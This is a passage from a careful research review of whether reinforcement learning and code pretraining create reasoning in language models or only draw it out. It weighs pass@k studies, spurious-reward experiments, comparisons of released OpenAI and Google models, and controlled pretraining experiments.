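Training more than doubled the score on a single attempt, but the base model solved at least as many Omni-MATH problems when both models had 256 attempts. A hypothetical example shows how training can improve results with one attempt but worsen them with 256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises the rate to 90 percent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 2 to 45 percent, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99 to 50 percent.

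The base models in Yue and colleagues' study did not overtake the trained ones as consistently as the researchers say. When they trained models with six different algorithms for a comparable time, the results were close to the base model's. On Omni-MATH, the trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, against 69.1 for the base model, and on MATH-500 all six scored slightly higher than it. The base model's lead was clearer elsewhere, for example about 9 points at k = 128 for a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

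The two models also tended to solve the same problems. Within the sampling limit, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a range of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

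Distillation, in which developers train a model on chains of thought written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the lack of widening under reinforcement learning more informative.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same crossover in a newer model. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.3 to 19.8 percent. At k = 64 the trained model still led by 8.6 points, but at k = 256 the two were level, at 61.6 percent for the base model and 61.4 for the trained one.

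### Right answers from wrong chains

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. A model that guesses only plausible numbers would do better. Some of the base models' success at large k may therefore be luck.

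To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved at all. The base model had answered 25 such problems, with at least one sound chain for 24 of them. On AIME, after removing problems that the model could sometimes guess directly, they found a sound chain for five of the six hard problems they could judge. These counts are small, but they show that not all of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

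Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked chains on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but counts a sample only if its answer and reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and had another language model judge every chain several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the base model soon caught up as k increased, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

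The weak point of this study is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same chain. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and reported results under lenient and strict rules for combining the judge's verdicts. The judge might still be biased toward chains written in the explicit style that reinforcement learning encourages.

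They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p_c be the share of solutions with sound chains, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. With many samples, the average weight on a sound chain under GRPO is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound chains lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do, so p_c rises. If p_c is zero, however, there are no sound chains to reinforce. The argument therefore supports a kind of elicitation, in which training picks out sound chains that the base model already writes and makes them common.

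In practice the improvement is uneven. Wen and colleagues found that many correct answers still came from flawed chains after training raised accuracy on easy questions close to 100 percent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that two measures of reasoning quality sometimes fell during such training. However, both rose on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy climbed from 11 to 56 percent.

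### Longer training

Another reply is that most of these experiments stopped too early or used only one kind of problem. Wen and colleagues write that *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also a loss in pass@k. They also write that *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting gap on recent programming problems. Lucky guesses can't explain that gap, because a program has to pass a series of tests. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), reinforcement learning with access to a code interpreter raised pass@k at every k.

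The last two of these compare the trained model with one that had already been fine-tuned or distilled, not with a base model. They show that reinforcement learning can widen a model's range, but leave open whether it can do so starting from a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can when the model trains on a planned sequence of problems. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore describe the effects of moderate training, and don't limit what longer or better training could do. In their own runs, though, longer training narrowed the range.

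No finite number of failed samples can prove that a base model cannot produce a correct solution. A correct chain of thought with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear in 1,024 attempts. Whether the model "has" the ability therefore depends on how improbable a correct chain can be and still count as evidence of it.

### Sampling whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good chains more common, a better way of sampling might do the same with no training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the idea that the answers a base model considers most probable also tend to be better reasoned. They sample from what they call the power distribution:

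π(y | q) = p(y | q)^α / Σ_{y′} p(y′ | q)^α

Here y is a complete response, and an α above 1 raises the probability of likely responses relative to unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, instead sharpens the distribution for each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

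Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has one continuation, so that response has probability 0.4. B has six equally likely continuations, so each of those responses has probability 0.1. With α = 4, the power distribution gives A a probability of about 98 percent, since 0.4⁴ is far larger than 6 × 0.1⁴. Sharpening the first token alone by the same amount gives A a probability of only 16 percent, and greedy decoding always picks B.

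Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a position in the current response, rewrites everything after it, and keeps either the new version or the old one depending on how probable each is. They report that when each model gives a single answer, base models sampled this way match and sometimes beat models trained by reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a different approximation to reach similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

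Zhang and colleagues could not get power sampling to match reinforcement learning on their own models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's base score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. For two other models, power sampling recovered 19 and 27 percent of the gain from training. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and more of the responses ended in repetition or with no answer. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and trained their own comparison models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that how well the method works depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

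Wang and Zhou's results suggest caution about choosing responses by their probability. When they chose the most probable of ten responses, PaLM-2 Large did worse than with greedy decoding. The ten included bare answers, which are short and so lose less probability than a long chain of reasoning does. High probability may be a useful guide for choosing among responses that all show their reasoning, but a poor one for choosing between those responses and bare answers.

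### Steering, and borrowing a few tokens

Other researchers have tried to identify what a reasoning model has that its base model lacks. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector for each of several reasoning behaviours. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal state as it writes, to make a behaviour more likely.

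To find the vectors, they ran a reasoning model's text through the base model and marked the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. They then adjusted each vector until adding it to the base model made the reasoning model's token more probable. In the test, the base model writes the answer while a classifier built from the reasoning model's internal activity selects which vector to add and when. They argue that if this hybrid performs about as well as the reasoning model, then the reasoning model has mostly learned when to use behaviours that the base model already had.

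This is weaker evidence of elicitation than chain-of-thought decoding provides. The vectors come from training on a reasoning model's text, so they can carry information that the base model lacked, even though they are tiny compared with its weights. The reasoning model also determines when the vectors are applied, and knowing when to check a result is arguably part of being able to reason.

A related experiment on backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, had a more mixed result. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived one vector from a base model and another from its reasoning version. The two were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had that effect on the base model, even though the base model's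 internal state contained something close to the right signal.

Zhang and colleagues borrowed tokens instead of vectors. They ran a base model and its trained version side by side. Where both preferred the same next token, the program sampled from the base model, and where they differed, it took the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 percent of positions. They also tried simpler changes, with these results on the 120 AIME problems:

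| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same start, base model's top choice where the two differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's choice where the two differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

One opening word recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. As in chain-of-thought decoding, the base model could write better solutions by itself once it had a different start. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word at places chosen by a fixed rule made the base model much worse. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only about 2 percent were opening or pausing words.

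The borrowed tokens recovered 90 percent of the gain, but the base model did not necessarily hold 90 percent of the ability. A response averages more than 6,000 tokens, so the 4 percent that were borrowed amount to about 250 choices, which can carry a lot of information. When the base model's top token replaced the trained model's at the same positions, most of the benefit after the opening disappeared. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling also matters mainly at a few uncertain points. The base model's uncertainty can help locate these points, but much of what reinforcement learning adds seems to be the ability to choose well at them.

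### Random rewards and unexecuted code

The most surprising evidence of elicitation comes from rewards that contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. One of them was a coin flip that ignored the solution altogether. The scores on MATH-500 rose as follows:

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
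|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so most of what this training drew out must have been in the model already. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an online post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task had a similar effect without any training, improving performance on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent.

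Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping holds back the rises of rare tokens more than those of common ones. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

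One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to solve problems by writing Python. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and after training with spurious rewards, more than 90 percent did. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. Prompts and rewards designed to make the model write more code also raised its score.

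However, the change of style does not account for the whole gain. If accuracy within each style stayed fixed, raising the share of answers containing code from 65 to 90 percent would raise the overall score from 49.4 percent (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0) to 57.6 percent, a gain of about 8 points rather than 21.4. Even if every answer contained code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one style. The figures may also overstate the benefit of code, since the model may choose it for easier problems.

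Rewards that worked for Qwen often failed in other models. Random and incorrect rewards left the scores of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 roughly unchanged or lowered them. Shao and colleagues suggest that these model families learned different behaviors in pretraining, so the same training amplified different behaviors in each.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that Qwen2.5 had seen common test problems in pretraining, so spurious rewards might help it recall answers rather than work them out. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with only 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and found that only accurate rewards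 brought steady improvement.

Shao and colleagues' own results fit this objection. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after all the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, and that its own training problems were clean. Clean training problems don't answer Wu and colleagues' objection, which is about the test.

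*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open and lists a third explanation, that the clipping effect is too weak to matter and that stronger models can improve under random rewards regardless of model family. Under all three explanations, training with spurious rewards is a case of elicitation. They differ over whether the training draws out a way of reasoning or remembered answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it draws out remembered answers.

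### Qwen's habit and the code hypothesis

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its solutions as programs, and that making it do so more often raised its mathematics score. This does not show that training on code produced the model's ability to reason, because they changed what the model did after pretraining and never varied the code in its pretraining data. The habit of writing solutions as programs must have come from the training data, but the model may solve problems better in code without code being the source of its ability to reason.

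Exposure to code alone can't explain the difference between the families either. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were also pretrained on code, but they did not respond to spurious rewards as Qwen did. The habit more likely comes from material in which programs solve mathematical problems, which a developer of a specialized mathematics model has good reason to include.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model's gains under reinforcement learning came mainly from the opposite shift, away from code and toward ordinary language. Rewards for correct answers sharply reduced the amount of code it wrote, while random rewards did not. If reasoning depended on code, this closely related model should not have done better by shifting to prose. The same study found two tasks on which spurious rewards helped a Llama model, which reasoned in a different style from Qwen.

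## Comparisons of released models, where the code claim began

The idea that training on code teaches models to reason predates the work on Qwen and came from comparing models that OpenAI had already released. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) made the case in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay they posted on 11 December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out. They wanted to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to a stage of its training, partly so that researchers outside OpenAI could reproduce those abilities. A week later, Fu (2022) published the same argument in Chinese as *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源*.

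### The argument of the essay

OpenAI had published papers on some of its models and only brief descriptions of others, so the three researchers had to infer part of the history. These are the models that matter most to their argument:

| Model | Likely training | Chain-of-thought reasoning, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| davinci, the original GPT-3 of 2020 | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | None |
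| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions | Weak |
| code-davinci-002, also called Codex | Text and code, probably followed by instructions | Strong |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 with further training to follow instructions | Strong |

Fu, Peng and Khot argued by elimination. The original GPT-3 could not reason in a chain of thought and the two "002" models of 2022 could, so they reasoned that something OpenAI did in between must have produced the ability. They saw two main changes, training on instructions and training on code. Text-davinci-001 had been trained on instructions but not on code, and it reasoned poorly, so they concluded that instruction training was probably not the cause. That left code as the "number one suspect".

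They added several observations in support. Google's PaLM, whose training data included 5 percent code, also improved with chain-of-thought prompting. HELM, a large evaluation by Liang and colleagues (2022), had found strong language reasoning in models trained on code, including code-cushman-001, which has only 12 billion parameters. Code-davinci-002 also had the best GSM8K results when the prompt contained complex worked solutions.

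Their intuition was that a procedural program solves a task step by step, much as a person would, and that object-oriented programming splits a complicated task into simpler ones. Peter Liu of Google Brain suggested that code might also help because a line of it may depend on a bracket or a function definition much further back, whereas the next word in a sentence usually depends on words close by.

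In their essay, Fu, Peng and Khot say chain-of-thought reasoning is likely a "magical side product of training on code". But they describe all their observations as correlations. They write that "there is still no hard evidence showing training on code is absolutely the reason", and they leave the source of the ability as an open research problem.

### Other things that changed

The argument by elimination fails if anything besides instructions and code changed between the two generations of models, and something probably did. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reader's summary of the essay, includes the caveat that code-davinci-002 was very probably not built on the original GPT-3. A new base model could have been trained for longer, or on more, newer or better-filtered text, and any of these differences might matter. OpenAI did not publish those details. Du and colleagues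 found that GSM8K scores start to rise once a model predicts ordinary text well enough, and more training of any kind can get a model to that point.

The essay also overstated one of its premises at first, saying that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. Denny Zhou, who helped introduce the technique, corrected this, and Fu, Peng and Khot changed the text to say that the model could do it but performed significantly worse.

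The first version of the paper by Wei and colleagues also supports the correction. It appeared in January 2022, before OpenAI offered either of the 002 models, and reports that "GPT-3 davinci" performed comparably to the largest LaMDA model. In that version, chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's score on MultiArith from 7.6 to 45.0 percent. The name "davinci" could mean the original GPT-3 or text-davinci-001, but according to the essay, neither had specific training on code.

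If earlier models already had the ability in a weaker form, the question is why it became stronger, and general improvements in pretraining are an obvious alternative to code as the explanation. Code would be a more natural explanation if the ability had been wholly absent before code training and present afterwards. The earlier models also weaken the claim that code is necessary, but they don't refute it, because GPT-3's web text will have included some code.

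The essay's figure for the amount of code does not help much either. Fu, Peng and Khot note that the 2021 Codex paper describes 159 gigabytes of code, about 28 percent of the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text. But that paper is about an earlier Codex with 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much code went into code-davinci-002.

Fu, Peng and Khot also held a version of the elicitation claim. They argued that instruction training only unlocks abilities a model already has. Their main reason was that it uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. They were less consistent about code. They named code training as the likely source of chain-of-thought reasoning, but elsewhere they grouped it with instruction training as something that unlocked abilities whose foundation was already in the original GPT-3. On the second view, code training drew out an ability the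 model had mostly learned from ordinary text.

### How the claim became firmer

Some later surveys repeated the conclusion without the hedge. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) states that GPT-3 had no training on code and "hence" lacks complex reasoning abilities such as solving mathematics problems. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), which covers how code helps language models act as agents, cites the essay for the claim that code in pretraining has improved chain-of-thought performance on many ordinary language tasks. The essay compares models that already existed, so citing it adds no evidence beyond those comparisons.

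*When Do Program-of-Thoughts Work for Reasoning?* (2023) states its conclusion more cautiously, writing that training on code "may" foster reasoning. But as evidence it says that Codex beats GPT-3.5 at arithmetic reasoning although both have the same number of parameters. In their tables of results, Wei and colleagues list 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and leave the size of Codex blank. Equal size was therefore an assumption, and two models of the same size can still differ in their data and training.

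A separate result about Codex may have made the code claim seem better supported than it was. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025) reprints figures from Gao and colleagues, who had Codex solve word problems by writing a Python program for an interpreter to run. Codex scored 72.0 percent on GSM8K this way, up from 65.6 percent with ordinary written steps. On a version of the benchmark with numbers of up to seven digits, its score rose from 23.1 to 61.2 percent. The interpreter does the arithmetic, so the advantage grows with the size of the numbers. All four scores come from the same model, so the result concerns only the form of the steps.

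### Codex against text-davinci-002

Wei and colleagues gave both of the 2022 models the same worked examples. SVAMP and ASDiv in this table are further sets of word problems:

| Benchmark | text-davinci-002, direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | code-davinci-002, direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
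| SVAMP | 65.7 | 68.9 | +3.2 | 69.9 | 76.4 | +6.5 |
| ASDiv | 70.3 | 71.3 | +1.0 | 74.0 | 80.4 | +6.4 |
| AQuA | 24.8 | 35.8 | +11.0 | 29.5 | 45.3 | +15.8 |
| MAWPS | 72.7 | 87.1 | +14.4 | 78.7 | 92.6 | +13.9 |

Codex scored higher than text-davinci-002 on all five datasets, with and without written steps, and gained more from the steps on four of them. On the fifth, MAWPS, Codex gained slightly fewer points, but it had less room to improve, and the steps reduced its errors by 65 percent, compared with 53 percent for text-davinci-002.

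Both models in the table had been through the same code training, because OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives this lineage and cites OpenAI's own index of its models. The 12-point difference in the models' gains on GSM8K therefore can't come from only one of them having been trained on code. It more likely reflects what OpenAI did to text-davinci-002 afterwards.

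Fu, Peng and Khot think, plausibly, that instruction training made text-davinci-002 worse at learning from examples in a prompt and better at tasks without examples. They attribute this to what OpenAI calls an "alignment tax", a loss of performance in exchange for behaviour closer to what people want. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in every prompt, which would favour code-davinci-002. The difference between the two models might shrink or reverse if the prompts contained only an instruction.

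It is partly understandable that researchers misread the pair. OpenAI introduced the name GPT-3.5 only later, in its index, and until then many people thought text-davinci-002 was a version of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues label it "GPT-3 175B" in their results.

The same pair of models appears in two studies of other kinds of reasoning. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) tests Codex (code-davinci-002) on everyday questions whose answers have a structure, such as a graph. The researchers rewrote the answers as code for Codex and compared it with text-davinci-002 and a smaller model, text-curie-001. They gave the models the same examples, and also tried the text models with code prompts and Codex with text prompts. But their hypothesis was that models of code are better at generating structured output, which would not show that code helps a model reason in sentences.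 The main text model, text-davinci-002, was also a descendant of Codex.

*The Magic of IF* (2023) compares code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 on abductive reasoning, which means finding a plausible explanation for what happened, and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if something had been different. In pairwise comparisons on 100 test examples, code-davinci-002 did better in every respect. When the researchers swapped the prompts, writing the problem as code helped text-davinci-002 with abductive reasoning but hurt it with counterfactual reasoning. They suggest that the counterfactual prompts contain more complicated code, which may be hard for a text model to understand. This explanation fits poorly with the fact that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on top of a code model, though instruction training may have weakened its ability to process code.

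A third model makes the label "trained on code" look even less informative. The 2025 survey also reprints results by Zhou and colleagues on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions:

| Model | Direct answering (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 |
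| text-davinci-002 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Least-to-most prompting breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, giving the model its earlier answers as it goes. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* reports that this method brought code-davinci-002 close to a perfect score with only 14 examples.

Code-davinci-001, the older code model, did worse than text-davinci-002 with every prompt except chain of thought, where both scored zero. With least-to-most prompting, the two code models are 39 points apart, while code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 are less than 24 points apart. So whatever OpenAI changed between its two code models made a bigger difference on this task than the later instruction training. Ordinary chain-of-thought examples helped none of the three models, which means that training on plenty of code doesn't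 guarantee a chain-of-thought gain on every task.

### Google's models

PaLM, LaMDA and UL2 are useful for testing whether code is necessary, because their developers described the training data and Wei and colleagues tested all three with the same examples as the OpenAI models.

| Model | Parameters | Code in the training data | Gain on GSM8K (points) | Gain on MAWPS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
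| PaLM | 8 billion | 5% | −0.8 | +4.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 5% | +20.3 | +18.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 5% | +39.0 | +14.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 12.5% | +7.8 | +14.7 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | Very little | +0.3 | +2.5 |

LaMDA's training data included some code, so LaMDA isn't evidence that a model can gain from chain-of-thought prompting without code. The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper describes the data as web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, and doesn't mention code. But the LaMDA paper, by Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), gives a finer breakdown, in which 12.5 percent of the data comes from programming sites, such as question-and-answer pages and tutorials, that mix code and text.

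LaMDA's data had more than twice PaLM's share of code, yet on GSM8K LaMDA gained less than half as much from chain-of-thought prompting as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, a model less than half its size. This counts against a simple relation between the amount of code and the gain. LaMDA's code may have been of the wrong kind, since PaLM's came from GitHub, where programmers store whole programs, but the two models differ in too many other ways to test this. For instance, half of LaMDA's data was dialogue, which may be a poor source of worked reasoning.

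The three PaLM models are a better-matched set, because Google trained them on the same mixture of data. Code made up 5 percent of that mixture, and the gain on GSM8K ranged from slightly negative to 39 points depending on the size of the model. Code could still be sufficient in a large enough model, but citing PaLM as a model that has code and can do chain-of-thought reasoning, without giving its size, leaves out an important condition.

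UL2 comes closest to a model trained without code. Its developers trained it on C4, a collection of web pages. To exclude code, C4's compilers had removed every page containing a curly bracket, but Python rarely needs curly brackets, so some code will have survived. UL2 barely gained from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, as the code hypothesis would predict, but it is also much smaller than the models that gained most.

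UL2's steps were better than that result suggests. Wei and colleagues also ran each equation in the models' written steps through a calculator. On MAWPS, UL2 had scored 16.6 percent directly and 19.1 percent with steps, and the calculator raised the score with steps to 42.7 percent. On SVAMP, the calculator raised the score with steps from 12.5 to 28.3 percent. UL2 was often setting up the right equation and then getting the arithmetic wrong. A model with very little code in its training data could therefore write useful steps, at least on easy problems and with a calculator doing the arithmetic.

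This is still weak evidence that code is unnecessary. Three of the four parts of MAWPS need only one or two steps, and direct answering had no calculator. On GSM8K, where problems take more steps, UL2 reached only 6.9 percent even with the calculator. None of Google's three model families has both a clear gain on multistep problems and training data known to be free of code, so they don't settle whether code is necessary.

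Wei and colleagues note that the gains did not carry over perfectly from one model to another, but they do not attribute the differences to code. They suggest that further work could examine how pretraining data and model design affect the gains.

### Comparing more models

The HELM result that Fu, Peng and Khot cite covers models from many developers, which reduces the risk of drawing a conclusion from one unusual pair. But the strongest code models in it came from OpenAI, which also had some of the strongest text models. The code models' high scores may reflect how good OpenAI was at training models in general.

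Kim and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by comparing open base models with versions of the same models that had further training on code. They tested entity tracking, which means following how things change through a text, such as what each box contains after someone moves objects between boxes. The versions with a lot of extra code training did better. These versions had also seen more data overall, but extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that more training alone was not the reason.

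This is better evidence for a benefit from code than any comparison between Codex and GPT-3, because the two models in each pair start from the same weights. Tracking the contents of several boxes also resembles tracking variables in a program. But Kim and colleagues measured how well models track entities, and a model can improve at that without benefiting any more from written reasoning steps. They also tested code added after ordinary pretraining, while the code hypothesis is usually about code included in pretraining.

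CogBench, by Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found no general benefit from fine-tuning on code. It tested 35 language models on experiments from cognitive psychology that measure, for example, how a model explores its options and weighs new evidence. These tasks are further from programming than entity tracking is, so the two results are compatible if training on code helps models track exact states but does little for judgement or learning from experience. CogBench doesn't measure whether training on code changes how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting either.

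### More differences than models

Adding more released models does not remove the main difficulty, which is that developers change many things at once. Suppose, for example, that an older model trained without code gains 8 points from written steps and a newer one trained with code gains 43. If better text and longer training would have raised the older model's gain to 38 points, code added only 5. If they would have raised it to 13, code added 30. The two released models have the same scores in either case, so testing them further cannot separate the possibilities.

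A company that expects its model to write software will add code to the training data, but it may also add more technical documentation, mathematics and carefully written explanations. The amount of code could then predict reasoning ability across released models even if the explanations alone produced that ability. Controlling for model size would not solve this problem, because a large model and a small one could be trained on the same mixture of data.

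Released models do have the advantage of being large. Few researchers can afford to train a model the size of PaLM twice, once with code and once without, so an effect that appears only at that size may be visible only in models that companies have already built. Released models could also refute the claim that code is necessary, even if they differ in other ways. But to measure what code adds, researchers have to train their own models, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) did by pretraining models of equal size on data with different proportions of code.

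## Pretraining experiments with and without code

Researchers who pretrain their own models can run the comparison the code hypothesis needs, between the chain-of-thought gains of two matched models, one trained with code and one without. If G is a model's gain, S its score with written steps and D its direct score, the effect of code on the gain is

G_code − G_text = (S_code − D_code) − (S_text − D_text)

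Rearranging the terms gives

G_code − G_text = (S_code − S_text) − (D_code − D_text)

Training on code increases the gain from chain-of-thought prompting only if it raises the chain-of-thought score more than the direct-answer score. Most pretraining studies measure only one of these two effects.

The result is also noisy because it combines four scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors in four such scores are independent, the combined standard error is about 3.2 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Random variation between training runs adds more noise.

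### Chains of thought supplied in the input

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, come closest to measuring all four scores. They pretrained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on mostly Chinese text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, a text-only model of the same size that another team had released. They tested both models on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and on E-KAR, a set of analogy questions from the Chinese civil service examination:

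| Test | Training data | Without a chain (%) | With a chain (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Text | 45.93 | 68.76 | 22.83 |
| ScienceQA | Text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | 24.24 |
| E-KAR | Text | 32.24 | 69.55 | 37.31 |
| E-KAR | Text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | 36.72 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model trained on code makes better use of a chain of thought, because it scores highest when using one. But a chain of thought raised scores by almost the same amount with and without code training. With code, the gain was 1.41 points larger on ScienceQA and 0.59 points smaller on E-KAR. The four E-KAR scores are consistent with a test of 335 questions. If that was its length, a chain of thought added 123 right answers with code (from 121 to 244) and 125 without it (from 108 to 233).

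The researchers put the chain into the input along with the question, then picked whichever answer option made the whole text most probable to the model, so neither model wrote its own chain. This tests how well a model gets from a given chain to an answer, P(a | q, c), not how likely it is to write a useful chain, P(c | q). A supplied explanation may also come close to stating the answer, which could account for much of the 37-point gain. Still, the text-only model gained about as much as the other one, so a model can use sound steps that someone else has written even with little or no code in pretraining.

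Without chain-of-thought prompting, the model trained on code did slightly better than the text-only model on all four general reasoning tests. On a logic test, the text-only model scored 36.36 percent, the model with code 40.90 percent, and a text-only model with 13 billion parameters 45.45 percent. These scores match 8, 9 and 10 right answers out of 22, so code's advantage on that test was probably a single question. But on DuReader, which requires finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, training on code lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 15.29 to 8.73.

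The two models differed in more than code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, almost 60 percent more than the text-only model's roughly 26.5 billion. The models also had different numbers of attention heads and slightly different optimizer settings. An improvement of a few points could come from the extra training alone.

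Ma and colleagues also tried adding code when they trained the text-only models to follow instructions. This raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's scores on programming, law and logic but lowered them on science and analogies. They conclude that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining than in instruction tuning, but differences this small only weakly support ranking one stage above the other.

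### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

A researcher who adds code to a pretraining corpus can hold fixed either the total amount of data or the amount of text. If the total is fixed, code replaces some of the text, and a lower score may only reflect the loss of that text. If the amount of text is fixed, the model with code trains for longer, which may be the only reason it scores higher. Petty and colleagues note that an experiment by Longpre and others, in which removing code made models worse at answering questions, did not control for the amount of data.

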